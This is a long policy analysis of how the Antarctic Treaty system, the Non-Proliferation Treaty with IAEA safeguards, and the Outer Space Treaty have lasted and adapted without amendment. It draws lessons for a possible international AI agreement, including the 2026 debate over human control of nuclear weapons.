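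The parties signed the Madrid Protocol on 4 October 1991, 28 months after Australia refused to sign the minerals convention and a little over three years after negotiators adopted that convention in Wellington. Nineteen states had signed the convention and none had ratified it, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*.

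Article 7 of the Protocol bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The Protocol also requires states to assess the environmental impact of planned activities, sets up a Committee for Environmental Protection to advise the yearly meetings, and puts detailed rules on subjects such as waste and wildlife in annexes. It could not take effect until every consultative party had ratified it, which took until January 1998. In 2005 the parties adopted an annex on who pays for environmental emergencies, but it still lacks enough ratifications to take effect. At Hiroshima, Japan urged the remaining states to approve it.

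The mining ban has no expiry date, although people often suppose it ends in 2048. Until then, changing it takes the agreement of all the consultative parties. From 2048, any one of them can call a conference to review the Protocol. A majority of the parties could adopt a change there, provided it included three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. All 26 would still have to ratify the change, and states could not lift the ban without a binding set of mining rules to replace it.

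Governments probably abandoned six years of work so quickly mainly because nobody was mining. A ban put no company out of business and eliminated no jobs, while the environmental campaign made support for mining politically damaging at home. The parties could also raise the new idea at their regular meeting and reuse the convention's work on environmental safeguards. Companies already earn large revenues from AI, so a similar reversal would meet much more resistance.

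### What consensus costs

The claimants accepted the treaty in large part because decisions require consensus. None of them would have let other states outvote it on what happens in land it regards as its own. But the rule also lets a single government block change, which has happened several times in the past few years.

In 2009 CCAMLR promised a system of marine protected areas across the Southern Ocean. It has created two, off the South Orkney Islands in 2009 and in the Ross Sea in 2016. In autumn 2026 it failed to add another for the tenth year in a row (Heath, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, 2026). China and Russia have led the opposition. At the 2025 meeting most members thought the proposals were ready to adopt, but Russia objected that they identified no threat from fishing, and China wanted better baseline data and a clear end date for each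 area (CCAMLR, *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission*, 2025).

These objections may be pretexts, but they reflect a real disagreement about who has to prove what. The commission reviews fishing rules every year but would rarely revisit a protected area, so members with fishing interests want more evidence before they agree to one. Most members answer that the convention calls for the best science available and doesn't let states wait for complete data. *Establishing marine protected areas in the Southern Ocean* (2025) likewise looks for structural obstacles as well as geopolitical ones.

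In 2026 China proposed its own protected area and a rewrite of the rules for creating them. Walters's *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (2026) found that the proposed rules mirror changes that Russia has sought. Campaigners were more hopeful. Members agreed to hold an extra meeting before the 2027 session to discuss a protected area around the Antarctic Peninsula and new krill rules, according to Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026).

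The krill fishery shows how much depends on what happens to a rule when states fail to agree. One rule, which has no end date, closes the main fishing area for the season when the catch reaches 620,000 tonnes. A second rule, which needed periodic renewal, spread the catch over four zones and allowed at most 155,000 tonnes from the zone beside the Antarctic Peninsula. It lapsed in 2024 when members could not agree to renew it. The following season, boats took 58% of the catch, about 362,000 tonnes, from the zone beside the Peninsula, where penguins and whales feed. That is more than twice the old limit, even though companies in an industry association had offered to keep to the lapsed limits. Chile's fleet did withdraw when the catch there reached 155,000 tonnes.

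CCAMLR's scientific committee concluded that the remaining rule was not precautionary by itself. China replied that the concentrated fishing had done no ecological harm. At the 2025 meeting, most members were willing to accept a temporary rule without a protected area attached, but there was no consensus. *The krill crisis* (Walters, 2026) reports that the fishery hit the 620,000-tonne limit again on 12 August 2026, more than three months before the season's end. The deadlock that ended the spreading rule has also protected the overall limit, because Norway and China want to raise it and others refuse. The need for consensus makes rules with no end date, such as the overall limit and the mining ban, hard to weaken, but it also means that a few states can block the renewal of a temporary rule.

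The consultative meetings have the same difficulty. In April 2026 the International Union for Conservation of Nature classed the emperor penguin as endangered because the sea ice on which it breeds is shrinking. At Hiroshima in May, an overwhelming majority of parties backed making it a specially protected species, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026). The meeting's chair told reporters that China "strongly opposed" the listing as premature and that Russia sided with China (GMA News, *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins*). Listing would have led to a plan to reduce other pressures on the birds, such as shipping and tourism, though it could not have stopped the ice from melting.

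Tourism is growing quickly, with almost 120,000 visitors in the 2024–25 season, and the parties are still negotiating a framework for it. Routine work continues on other matters. The Hiroshima meeting created two new protected areas, on a smaller scale than CCAMLR's, and revised the management plans of thirteen others. CCAMLR renewed dozens of measures in 2025 and added one against illegal fishing, as Mongabay (2025) reported. The matters that stall are those that a powerful state sees as against its interests.

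### Did the treaty last because little was at stake?

The seal convention regulated an industry that never came back, and the mining ban prohibited something no company was ready to do, so neither shows that states would accept a real economic loss to keep the regime going. This partly supports the sceptical view that the Antarctic Treaty proves very little about durability because Antarctica had nothing anyone could profitably take.

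The objection is much weaker when applied to 1959. The parties had territory and military advantage at stake, and they included both superpowers and three states with overlapping claims. Wars elsewhere have not broken the regime either. Britain and Argentina stayed in the treaty when they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, and Russia and Ukraine are still consultative parties. At CCAMLR's 2025 meeting, Ukraine protested that Russia had imprisoned one of its scientists over his work for the commission, and both countries remained members.

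Krill fishing is the best test of whether the regime can survive commercial interests. The industry sells krill for fish feed, pet food and dietary supplements. One Norwegian company took 52% of the 2025 catch (De Augustinis, 2026, *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica*), and the Chinese and Norwegian governments both support their fleets. Commercial interests have made agreement harder, but no member has left CCAMLR over krill. The fishery is still under 1% of the world's marine catch, so the stakes are modest.

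A state that can block new rules has little reason to leave. China and Russia can prevent limits they dislike while keeping their votes, their stations and their right to inspect everyone else's. The veto therefore probably helps the regime last, even though it slows adaptation. Mining could give a state a reason to leave, because it would need other states' consent to lift the ban. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from a Polish think tank, suggests that China may turn to minerals after 2048. China's present interests are marine life and rivalry with the United States in space, in which its Antarctic research stations play an important role. The treaty does little to obstruct either.

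## How has the Non-Proliferation Treaty lasted without an amendment?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970, and its parties have never amended it. As in Antarctica, they have put new rules in separate agreements. The stakes are much higher than in Antarctica, where the parties mostly gave up things that nobody was doing yet. The NPT requires nearly every government to go without nuclear weapons and lets five others keep theirs. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

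### The bargain of 1968

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, sorts its parties into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Because the date is fixed, no country can gain the status by building a bomb later. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

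Non-nuclear states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (Article III). In exchange, Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy and promises them access to equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming. Inspectors can check whether a country is making a bomb, but the treaty sets no deadline for these negotiations and no inspector checks that they happen, so this promise is less firm.

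Article VIII makes it very hard to rebalance this bargain. Any party can propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can force a conference on it. An amendment passes only if a majority of all parties vote for it, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The Board has 35 members and always includes the countries with the most advanced nuclear industries. A majority that includes all the same states must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect.

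Suppose the parties wanted to amend the treaty to stop more countries from enriching uranium, the process that makes reactor fuel and, if continued for longer, bomb material. At least 96 of the 191 parties would have to vote for the amendment and then ratify it. Any of the five nuclear-weapon states, or any of roughly thirty other governments on the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, could block it at either stage. Even if the amendment took effect, it would bind only the states that ratified it, so a country that wanted to enrich uranium could refuse to ratify and remain under the old text.

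The parties have therefore left even obsolete passages in place. In the 1960s engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas, and Article V obliges the nuclear-weapon states to share the benefits at a low price. Both superpowers later gave up the idea, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. In 2000 the NPT's parties agreed to interpret Article V in light of that treaty, so they did not have to amend it.

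### How inspectors gained new rights after Iraq

The drafters left the details of inspection out of the treaty. Article III requires each non-nuclear state to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA and accept its "safeguards", the agency's term for its inspections and its accounting of nuclear material. These safeguards must cover all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, but the agreements set out the methods, based on a model that the IAEA's Board approves.

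Under the original inspection model, from the early 1970s, a state declared its nuclear material and the facilities that held it. Inspectors measured the material at agreed points and compared the results with the state's records. This could reveal that a state had taken plutonium from a declared reactor, but it was a poor way to find a second programme that the state had never declared.

Iraq was a party to the NPT and admitted IAEA inspectors, who found nothing seriously wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, the complex where the IAEA had been inspecting Iraq's declared reactors.

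The IAEA responded first by using powers that the existing agreements already gave it, such as taking environmental samples at places its inspectors could visit. It needed new legal authority for other measures, so in May 1997 its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol. Each state that accepts it signs a protocol to its own agreement with the IAEA, so the NPT itself doesn't change. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) explains that the protocol is meant to let inspectors give assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

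| | Safeguards agreement alone | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state reports | Its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Also uranium mines, nuclear waste, fuel research that uses no nuclear material, and trade in specialised equipment |
| Where inspectors normally go | Agreed points in declared facilities | Any building on a nuclear site, and other places where they have a question to settle |
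| What they can best detect | Declared material that has gone missing | Signs of a programme the state has not declared |

Inspectors using the wider access usually give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the trade reports cover a "Trigger List" of items useful for making weapons. The reports matter because a secret programme usually has to buy equipment.

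Australia signed the first Additional Protocol in September 1997, and it was in force by December. At the end of 2024, 137 of the world's 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only a safeguards agreement, and four had neither.

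An amendment could hardly have worked as well. Brazil, which enriches uranium and often sits on the Board, has no Additional Protocol and opposes making it the standard for safeguards, as Hiroshima for Peace reports. Under Article VIII, Brazil alone could have kept the new inspections from binding anyone. Under the route the IAEA took, Australia accepted them within three months, while Brazil stayed out.

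The weakness of additional protocols is that states can refuse them, and a government with something to hide has the strongest reason to do so. Egypt and Syria had no protocol at the end of 2024, and the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows that Algeria signed one in 2018 but had not brought it into force.

The IAEA had a similar experience with states that hold very little nuclear material. A special protocol exempted them from most inspections, but in 2005 the Board decided it was too lenient and approved a stricter version. The agency no longer issues findings for states that keep the old version, which gives them some reason to switch. Nearly two decades later, 15 states still had not switched, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

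An AI agreement could borrow this design by putting the duty to accept inspection in the treaty and the methods in agreements with an agency whose board can update them. Speed would be a problem. The IAEA took six years to get from the discovery in Iraq to the model protocol, and 27 years later about a quarter of the states without nuclear weapons had still not brought it into force.

### What the non-nuclear states got for permanence

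The NPT began with a limited term. Article X required a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect, where a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The United States and its allies wanted the treaty to be permanent, while many non-nuclear states saw the decision as their best chance to demand something in return. On 11 May 1995, once it was clear that a majority supported indefinite extension, the parties adopted it without a vote.

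According to America's Best History, the extension was part of a package in which the parties also agreed on a stronger process for reviewing the treaty and a set of principles, which included completing a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. A separate resolution called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

Diplomats finished the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. The Middle East zone doesn't exist. The parties agreed on 13 steps towards disarmament at the 2000 review conference and on a 64-point plan in 2010 (Gaillot 2026, *Is the NPT too big to fail?*). The nuclear-weapon states have carried out little of either.

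Critics of the 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely argue that it took away the non-nuclear states' leverage. Before then, the nuclear-weapon states had to worry that the treaty might be extended only briefly. Afterwards, a dissatisfied party could only complain, block a final document or leave, and leaving is an extreme step. The parties tried to limit the damage by saying that indefinite extension does not mean the nuclear-weapon states may keep their weapons indefinitely. The first draft for the 2026 conference included that principle, but the last draft did not, according to the United Nations' record.

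The loss of leverage probably explains less than the critics think. The superpowers' arsenals grew to their peak in the 1980s, when the treaty still had an end date, and then fell steeply as relations between Washington and Moscow improved. They continued to fall for years after 1995. The threat to let the treaty lapse was also hard to carry out, since doing so would have freed a country's own neighbours to build bombs.

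### Three failed conferences

The parties review the treaty about every five years and adopt the results by consensus. They failed to reach consensus in 1980, 1990 and 2005, but had never failed three times in a row until now.

In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for a conference on the Middle East zone. That conference would have drawn attention to Israel's nuclear weapons. In 2022 Russia alone objected to the final document because it referred to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops had occupied. The dispute in 2026 was over Iran. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and began attacking Iran again in February 2026, two months before the conference opened in New York.

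The last draft's paragraph on compliance, still in brackets, ended by declaring that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, cite diplomats as saying that the US delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused it and objected that negotiators had removed an earlier passage about the attacks on its facilities. On 22 May the conference's president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, announced there was no consensus and did not put the text to a decision. The United States then proposed adopting only the section on improving the review process, but Russia and China opposed that.

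*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) points out that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. But regional disputes may not have been the main obstacle in 2026. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to *Out of the Ashes* (Meier, 2026), Viet said afterwards that these states would not have been ready to make progress on disarmament even if the dispute over Iran had been resolved.

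Review conferences adopt decisions by consensus out of custom, not because they are legally required to. Meier notes that the rules of procedure allow a vote on matters of substance after a 48-hour delay, though no review conference has ever adopted a decision that way. The president of the 2022 conference was tempted to call a vote, which could have produced a document over one state's objection. But Meier warns that voting might let states adopt the parts they like and drop the rest, which would break up the bargain. A document that the nuclear-weapon states had voted against would also have little effect on them.

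### What the 2026 conference discussed about AI

The NPT has no rules on how nuclear-weapon states operate their weapons, but several parties wanted the final document to address AI in nuclear command and control, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. An early draft called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times. According to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*, many states supported this, and several wanted it to explicitly cover decisions on using the weapons.

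Support for the wording was unusually broad. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, along with Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of it. Russia called the reference unnecessary. The third revised draft replaced it with a general mention of discussions on the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies (Elbahtimy, 2026, *One Day To Go*).

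No nuclear-weapon state openly defends giving up human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Kimball (2026) documents in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that, in their national reports to the same conference, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" and Russia described human judgment as decisive. All five nuclear-weapon states have made some commitment of this kind, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), but they have no agreed definitions.

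Sethi and Samudra suspect that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. Russia may also have another motive. In 2024 it had opposed terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law doesn't clearly define them. Either way, a statement that each government was willing to make alone was dropped in a negotiation where any of them could strike it out.

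The 75 countries committed to the separate Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons went further at a UN conference, where on 4 December 2026 they called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### North Korea left, and Iran stayed

Only one country has ever announced its withdrawal from the NPT. North Korea joined in 1985 but did not let the IAEA apply full safeguards until 1992. The inspectors' measurements that year suggested that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked for a special inspection of two more sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave the three months' notice that Article X requires. It suspended the withdrawal one day before the notice ran out, after talks with the United States.

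On 10 January 2003 North Korea revived its withdrawal, arguing that it had already served nearly all of the notice period in 1993 and did not need to give notice again. The following month the IAEA's Board declared it in further breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The NPT's parties issued no statement of their own, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Its legal status under the treaty is still unsettled, so some count 191 parties and others 190.

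Inspectors detected the problem more than ten years before North Korea withdrew from the treaty, but governments then failed to agree on a response that would change its mind. Better inspection rules would not have resolved this disagreement, which has since widened. In 2026 Russia objected to a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, saying "this issue is closed", and negotiators deleted the paragraph.

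After an opposition group revealed undeclared nuclear sites in 2002, Iran signed an Additional Protocol, applied it voluntarily until 2006 and never ratified it. It applied the protocol again from January 2016 under a deal with the United States and five other powers. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board voted 19 to 3 that Iran was in breach of its safeguards agreement, with Russia and China against. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Arms Control Today reported in October 2026 that the IAEA had since referred Iran to the Security Council.

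Iran remained a party throughout, although some observers had feared it would leave before the 2026 conference. The layered design probably helped, since Iran could protest by dropping the newest layer of inspections without leaving the treaty. That kept the treaty intact, but inspectors could see much less of Iran's programme just as it was growing.

The Board's vote also shows why the inspection side of the regime can act when the review conferences can't. The Board decides by majority, so it adopted the finding over the opposition of Russia and China, either of which could have blocked it at a review conference.

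### A regime in decline, or one that members won't leave?

Many specialists think the regime is decaying. *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) warns that the treaty could fade into irrelevance without anyone leaving it. New START, the last treaty that limited US and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and China has added about a hundred warheads a year since 2023. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) argues that a treaty's strength comes from its members' continued acceptance, so failed conferences matter even though inspections continue. On this view, the failures show that members no longer agree on what the treaty is for. A US delegate said in his closing speech that it is called the non-proliferation treaty, "not the nuclear disarmament treaty", a description few non-nuclear states would accept.

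Others point to the treaty's results. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) is pessimistic about the conference but calls the treaty's record on proliferation impressive by historical standards. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear risks, credits the NPT and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters after the conference closed in May that the parties' legal obligations remain.

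It is unclear how much the treaty itself has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Every country that has acquired them since 1970 did so outside the treaty or after leaving it. The treaty may have restrained its parties, or the governments most determined to have a bomb may never have joined. Many others had little need of one because they had American or Soviet protection. But some governments that joined did want a bomb. Iraq and Libya both ran secret weapons programmes while they were parties, and neither got one, although a war rather than the treaty's inspectors exposed Iraq's programme.

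The absence of withdrawals since 2003 is weaker evidence of the treaty's health than it looks, because a slowly weakening treaty could easily have the same record. One state has withdrawn in 56 years. At that rate, the chance of no withdrawals in the eleven years since the 2015 conference would be about 80%. If the yearly risk had doubled in 2015, the chance would still be about 67%.

Even governments that are angry about disarmament have a practical reason to stay. A non-nuclear state that left would lose much of its access to foreign nuclear technology and alarm its neighbours, while the nuclear-weapon states would keep their arsenals. The war with Iran may have made staying less attractive to some of these governments. Sethi and Samudra expect attacks by nuclear-armed states on non-nuclear ones to make non-nuclear states reconsider their security. Their governments can see that Iran was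 bombed while it was in the treaty, and that North Korea has not been bombed since it left and built nuclear weapons.

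## How has the Outer Space Treaty coped without a body to update it?

The parties to the Outer Space Treaty have no scheduled meetings like the ITU's radio conferences, the yearly Antarctic meetings or the NPT's review conferences, and they have never amended the text. Even so, no state has left, and the treaty is still gaining members. *Pengukuhan Ekosistem Perundangan Angkasa Negara di Peringkat Antarabangsa* (2026), a notice from Malaysia's science ministry, MOSTI, counts 118 parties. Governments have written the newer rules elsewhere, first in further treaties and later mostly in voluntary guidelines, national laws and agreements among like-minded states.

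### What the treaty settles and what it leaves open

Article II bars states from claiming territory in space or on the Moon, whether by declaring sovereignty, by occupying a site or "by any other means". Article IV prohibits states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them.

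Article VI was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States, which did not. It has aged well because governments must supervise their companies but can choose how. Each writes its own licensing law and can revise it as the industry changes. The US government meets this duty for SpaceX, founded 35 years after the treaty, by licensing its launches. Malaysia passed a space law in 2022 and ratified the treaty in October 2025, according to *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, a United Nations transcript from April 2026.

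The drafters left important terms undefined, including "outer space" itself. States have never agreed on where airspace ends, and *Legal Subcommittee* (2026), from the UN's space office (UNOOSA), still lists the question on that year's agenda. The treaty also provides for little inspection. Article XII lets parties visit each other's stations and vehicles on the Moon with reasonable notice, but no article lets anyone inspect a satellite in orbit, where nearly all space activity takes place.

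The nearest thing the treaty has to a conference of the parties is the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which drafted it, but the two have different members. The Secure World Foundation (2025), a space policy non-profit, found that 86 states belonged to both, 18 sat on the committee without having joined the treaty, and 30 had joined the treaty but had no seat on the committee. The committee decides everything by consensus, and its decisions are not binding.

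### Why has nobody amended it?

The Outer Space Treaty looks easy to amend under Article XV, since a majority of the parties, now 60 of 118, is enough and no state has a veto. The NPT is much harder to amend. The parties have never amended either treaty, so a difficult procedure can't fully explain why treaties go unamended.

States have added separate treaties instead of amending the Outer Space Treaty partly because an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a separate treaty achieves the same result with less effort. The Moon Agreement of 1979, for example, needed only five ratifications to take effect. As in Antarctica, a separate treaty also leaves the original text closed, so no government can use the negotiations to reopen the rules on nuclear weapons or territory.

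The lack of a conference probably matters too, because a government that wanted an amendment would have to get other governments to accept it one at a time. But a scheduled review doesn't guarantee change. The Moon Agreement has an almost identically worded amendment clause, and it also required the UN General Assembly to consider a review ten years after it took effect. In 1994, the Assembly decided to take no action.

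The main reason is probably that the leading space powers don't want new binding rules. In the April 2026 transcript, the US delegate calls the existing legal framework effective, rejects further binding agreements on fundamental issues, and offers to discuss non-binding principles instead. An amendment the United States refused would not bind the country that launches the most satellites.

### Four more treaties

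In the treaty's first twelve years, governments were willing to make binding rules, and COPUOS drafted four more treaties, each expanding on a subject that the original had covered in a sentence or two.

| Opened for signature | Treaty | Main duties | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Rescue Agreement | Help astronauts in distress, and return them and any fallen space objects | 100 |
| 1972 | Liability Convention | Pay for damage that one's space objects cause | 100 |
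| 1975 | Registration Convention | Keep a register of launched objects and report them to the UN | 79 |
| 1979 | Moon Agreement | Share the benefits of lunar resources under a future international regime | 17 |

The Liability Convention gives governments a financial reason to supervise their companies. A launching state owes compensation for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981.

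The Moon Agreement was an attempt to write rules before the technology existed. Article 11 declares the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and bars anyone from owning them while they are still in the ground. The parties put off drafting mining rules until mining was "about to become feasible", when they promised to set up a regime to govern it and share the benefits equitably (United Nations).

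The United States, the Soviet Union and China never signed the Moon Agreement. American space enthusiasts campaigned against it because they feared that sharing the benefits of space resources would deter private investment. Saudi Arabia, one of the few parties, withdrew effective January 2024. The agreement is still in force, but it binds almost none of the countries planning to go to the Moon.

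The Antarctic minerals convention failed in a similar way, but a mining ban soon replaced it. The Moon has no such ban, perhaps because no environmental campaign made lunar mining unpopular and some governments and companies hoped to profit from it.

### Guidelines

After 1979 COPUOS turned to soft law. The 1967 treaty does not mention space debris, so in 2007 the committee adopted seven voluntary guidelines on it, including one against destroying satellites on purpose. China had blown up one of its own satellites that January, creating more than 3,000 trackable fragments, and it joined the consensus a few months later. Russia also accepted the guidelines, but in 2021 it destroyed an old satellite with a missile, creating about 1,500 fragments.

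The guidelines have worked better on companies than on armed forces, because governments can write them into companies' licences. The Malaysian delegate in the April transcript says Malaysia's licensing keeps its space activities in line with the UN guidelines. In 2022 US regulators gave operators five years to remove a low-orbit satellite after its mission ends, a stricter limit than the usual international one.

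In 2019, after nine years of work, COPUOS adopted 21 further guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities. Two of them ask states to share operators' contact details and to check for likely collisions throughout a satellite's flight. Martinez (2026) reports in *COPUOS at a turning point* that in June 2026 an expert group still could not agree on recommendations for putting these two into practice.

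At the same session the whole committee failed to adopt its report, which left it without an agreed agenda for 2027. Delegates had argued over whether documents should refer to "developing countries", a term that the United States rejects and China wants to keep. Martinez also blames the UN's shortage of cash and the committee's growth. COPUOS has 110 members, up from 28 when it drafted the treaty, and any one of them can block a decision.

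### National laws and the Artemis Accords

In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own and sell resources they extract from asteroids or the Moon, while disclaiming any US sovereignty there. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. Supporters compare space mining to fishing on the high seas, where trawlers own their catch although no state owns the water. Critics answer that a company can own lunar ice only if some government enforces its title, which comes close to the national appropriation that Article II forbids. The treaty's text does not settle the argument, and the parties have no court or board that can settle it for them.

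The United States then sought allies for this position, and in October 2020 it and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and other bodies. The signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also agree to announce "safety zones" around their operations, to apply the vague duty in Article IX to consult other states about harmful interference. Countries can sign without taking part in the US-led Artemis programme or having a space programme at all (*Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal*, 2026).

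The United States counted 61 signatories to the Accords in April 2026, and NASA (2026) welcomed Uzbekistan as the 77th in October. If enough of the 77 are also parties to the treaty, they might already be able to pass an amendment on space resources under Article XV. They have little reason to try, since the Accords give them a common position without ratification or legal duties.

Russia and China have not signed the Artemis Accords, and without the agreement of all the treaty's parties, the Accords cannot settle the meaning of Article II for everyone. COPUOS has a working group on the subject, which hopes to reach consensus on recommended principles by 2027, according to another United Nations transcript. That looks optimistic given the committee's recent record.

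### The gap over weapons in orbit

Article IV bans states from putting nuclear weapons in orbit, but not conventional ones. It also does not ban firing a missile from the ground at someone else's satellite, or sending nuclear warheads through space on the way to a target on Earth. Its rule that activities must be exclusively peaceful covers the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not the space between them.

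Governments began to probe the treaty's limits early. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union tested a missile that would put a warhead on an orbital path and bring it down before it completed one orbit. US officials concluded that this did not break the treaty, partly because the weapon never made a full orbit.

In 2024 the US government accused Russia of developing a nuclear-armed satellite that could destroy other satellites. In 1962, before the Outer Space Treaty, the United States exploded a nuclear device about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The test damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites that were in orbit or went up in the following weeks, according to *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* (Cotterell, 2026). About 15,800 working satellites are in orbit today.

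On 24 April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to affirm that all parties must comply with Article IV. The draft also stressed the need for further measures, including binding ones, with effective verification. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt First-Ever Resolution on Arms Race*). Russia argued that the Council should oppose weapons of every kind in space. Its own draft to that effect failed on 20 May, with seven of the nine votes it needed. The United States, Britain, France and four others voted against it (UN News, *Second draft resolution on weapons-free outer space fails in Security Council*).

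The Russian veto did not change the law, since Article IV already bound Russia. That December the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, affirmed the same obligation by 167 votes to 4, with six abstentions, including China's (United Nations). The resolution is not binding and created no way to check compliance.

In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, confirmed for the first time that the United States has weapons in orbit, without describing them (Catalini and Toropin (2026), in *US acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons*). The planned "Golden Dome" missile defence would add interceptors in space. Article IV permits these weapons as long as they are conventional. The disclosure makes the US vote of May 2024 easier to understand, although US officials had also long objected that Russian proposals left out missiles fired from the ground.

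In November a US Defense Intelligence Agency report concluded that Russia is developing a nuclear-armed satellite (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). Three days later German media reported that NATO intelligence expected Russia to launch one, called Sputnik-S, before the end of the year (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). Russia's embassy in Berlin called the reports propaganda. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear weapons expert, said he doesn't think there is evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit (Cole, 2026, *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*).

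Outsiders have no agreed way to find out who is right. Cotterell points out that no international agreement, including the Outer Space Treaty, has a procedure for checking whether a satellite carries a nuclear weapon. Three think tanks reported in November that verification is feasible, and suggested inspecting satellites before launch and testing ways to detect a warhead in orbit. The parties could adopt such methods without amending Article IV, but Russia would have to admit the inspectors.

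The treaty has two gaps. Article IV's wording leaves out conventional weapons in orbit, and more precise drafting would have helped only if the superpowers had been willing to give those weapons up. Article IV does ban nuclear weapons in orbit, but the problem is checking that states comply.

### Is this treaty a model for AI?

Verity Harding, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, argued in a blog post reported by Quartz that the treaty offers a roadmap for governing AI. In her account, the superpowers reached agreement at a time at least as dangerous as the present by keeping the text short and leaving out what they couldn't agree on, so a legal framework already existed when people landed on the Moon. The treaty did take effect 21 months before the first landing, and no state is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

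But the superpowers gave up very little. By 1967 both could hit each other with missiles launched from the ground or from submarines, which were cheaper and easier to control than bombs in orbit. The treaty did not ban conventional weapons in orbit, and at least one of the superpowers has since deployed them. An AI treaty that covered only what was easy to agree on could leave out the systems that governments most want to build. Even easy points can be hard to put into words, as the NPT's parties found in 2026 with human control over nuclear weapons.

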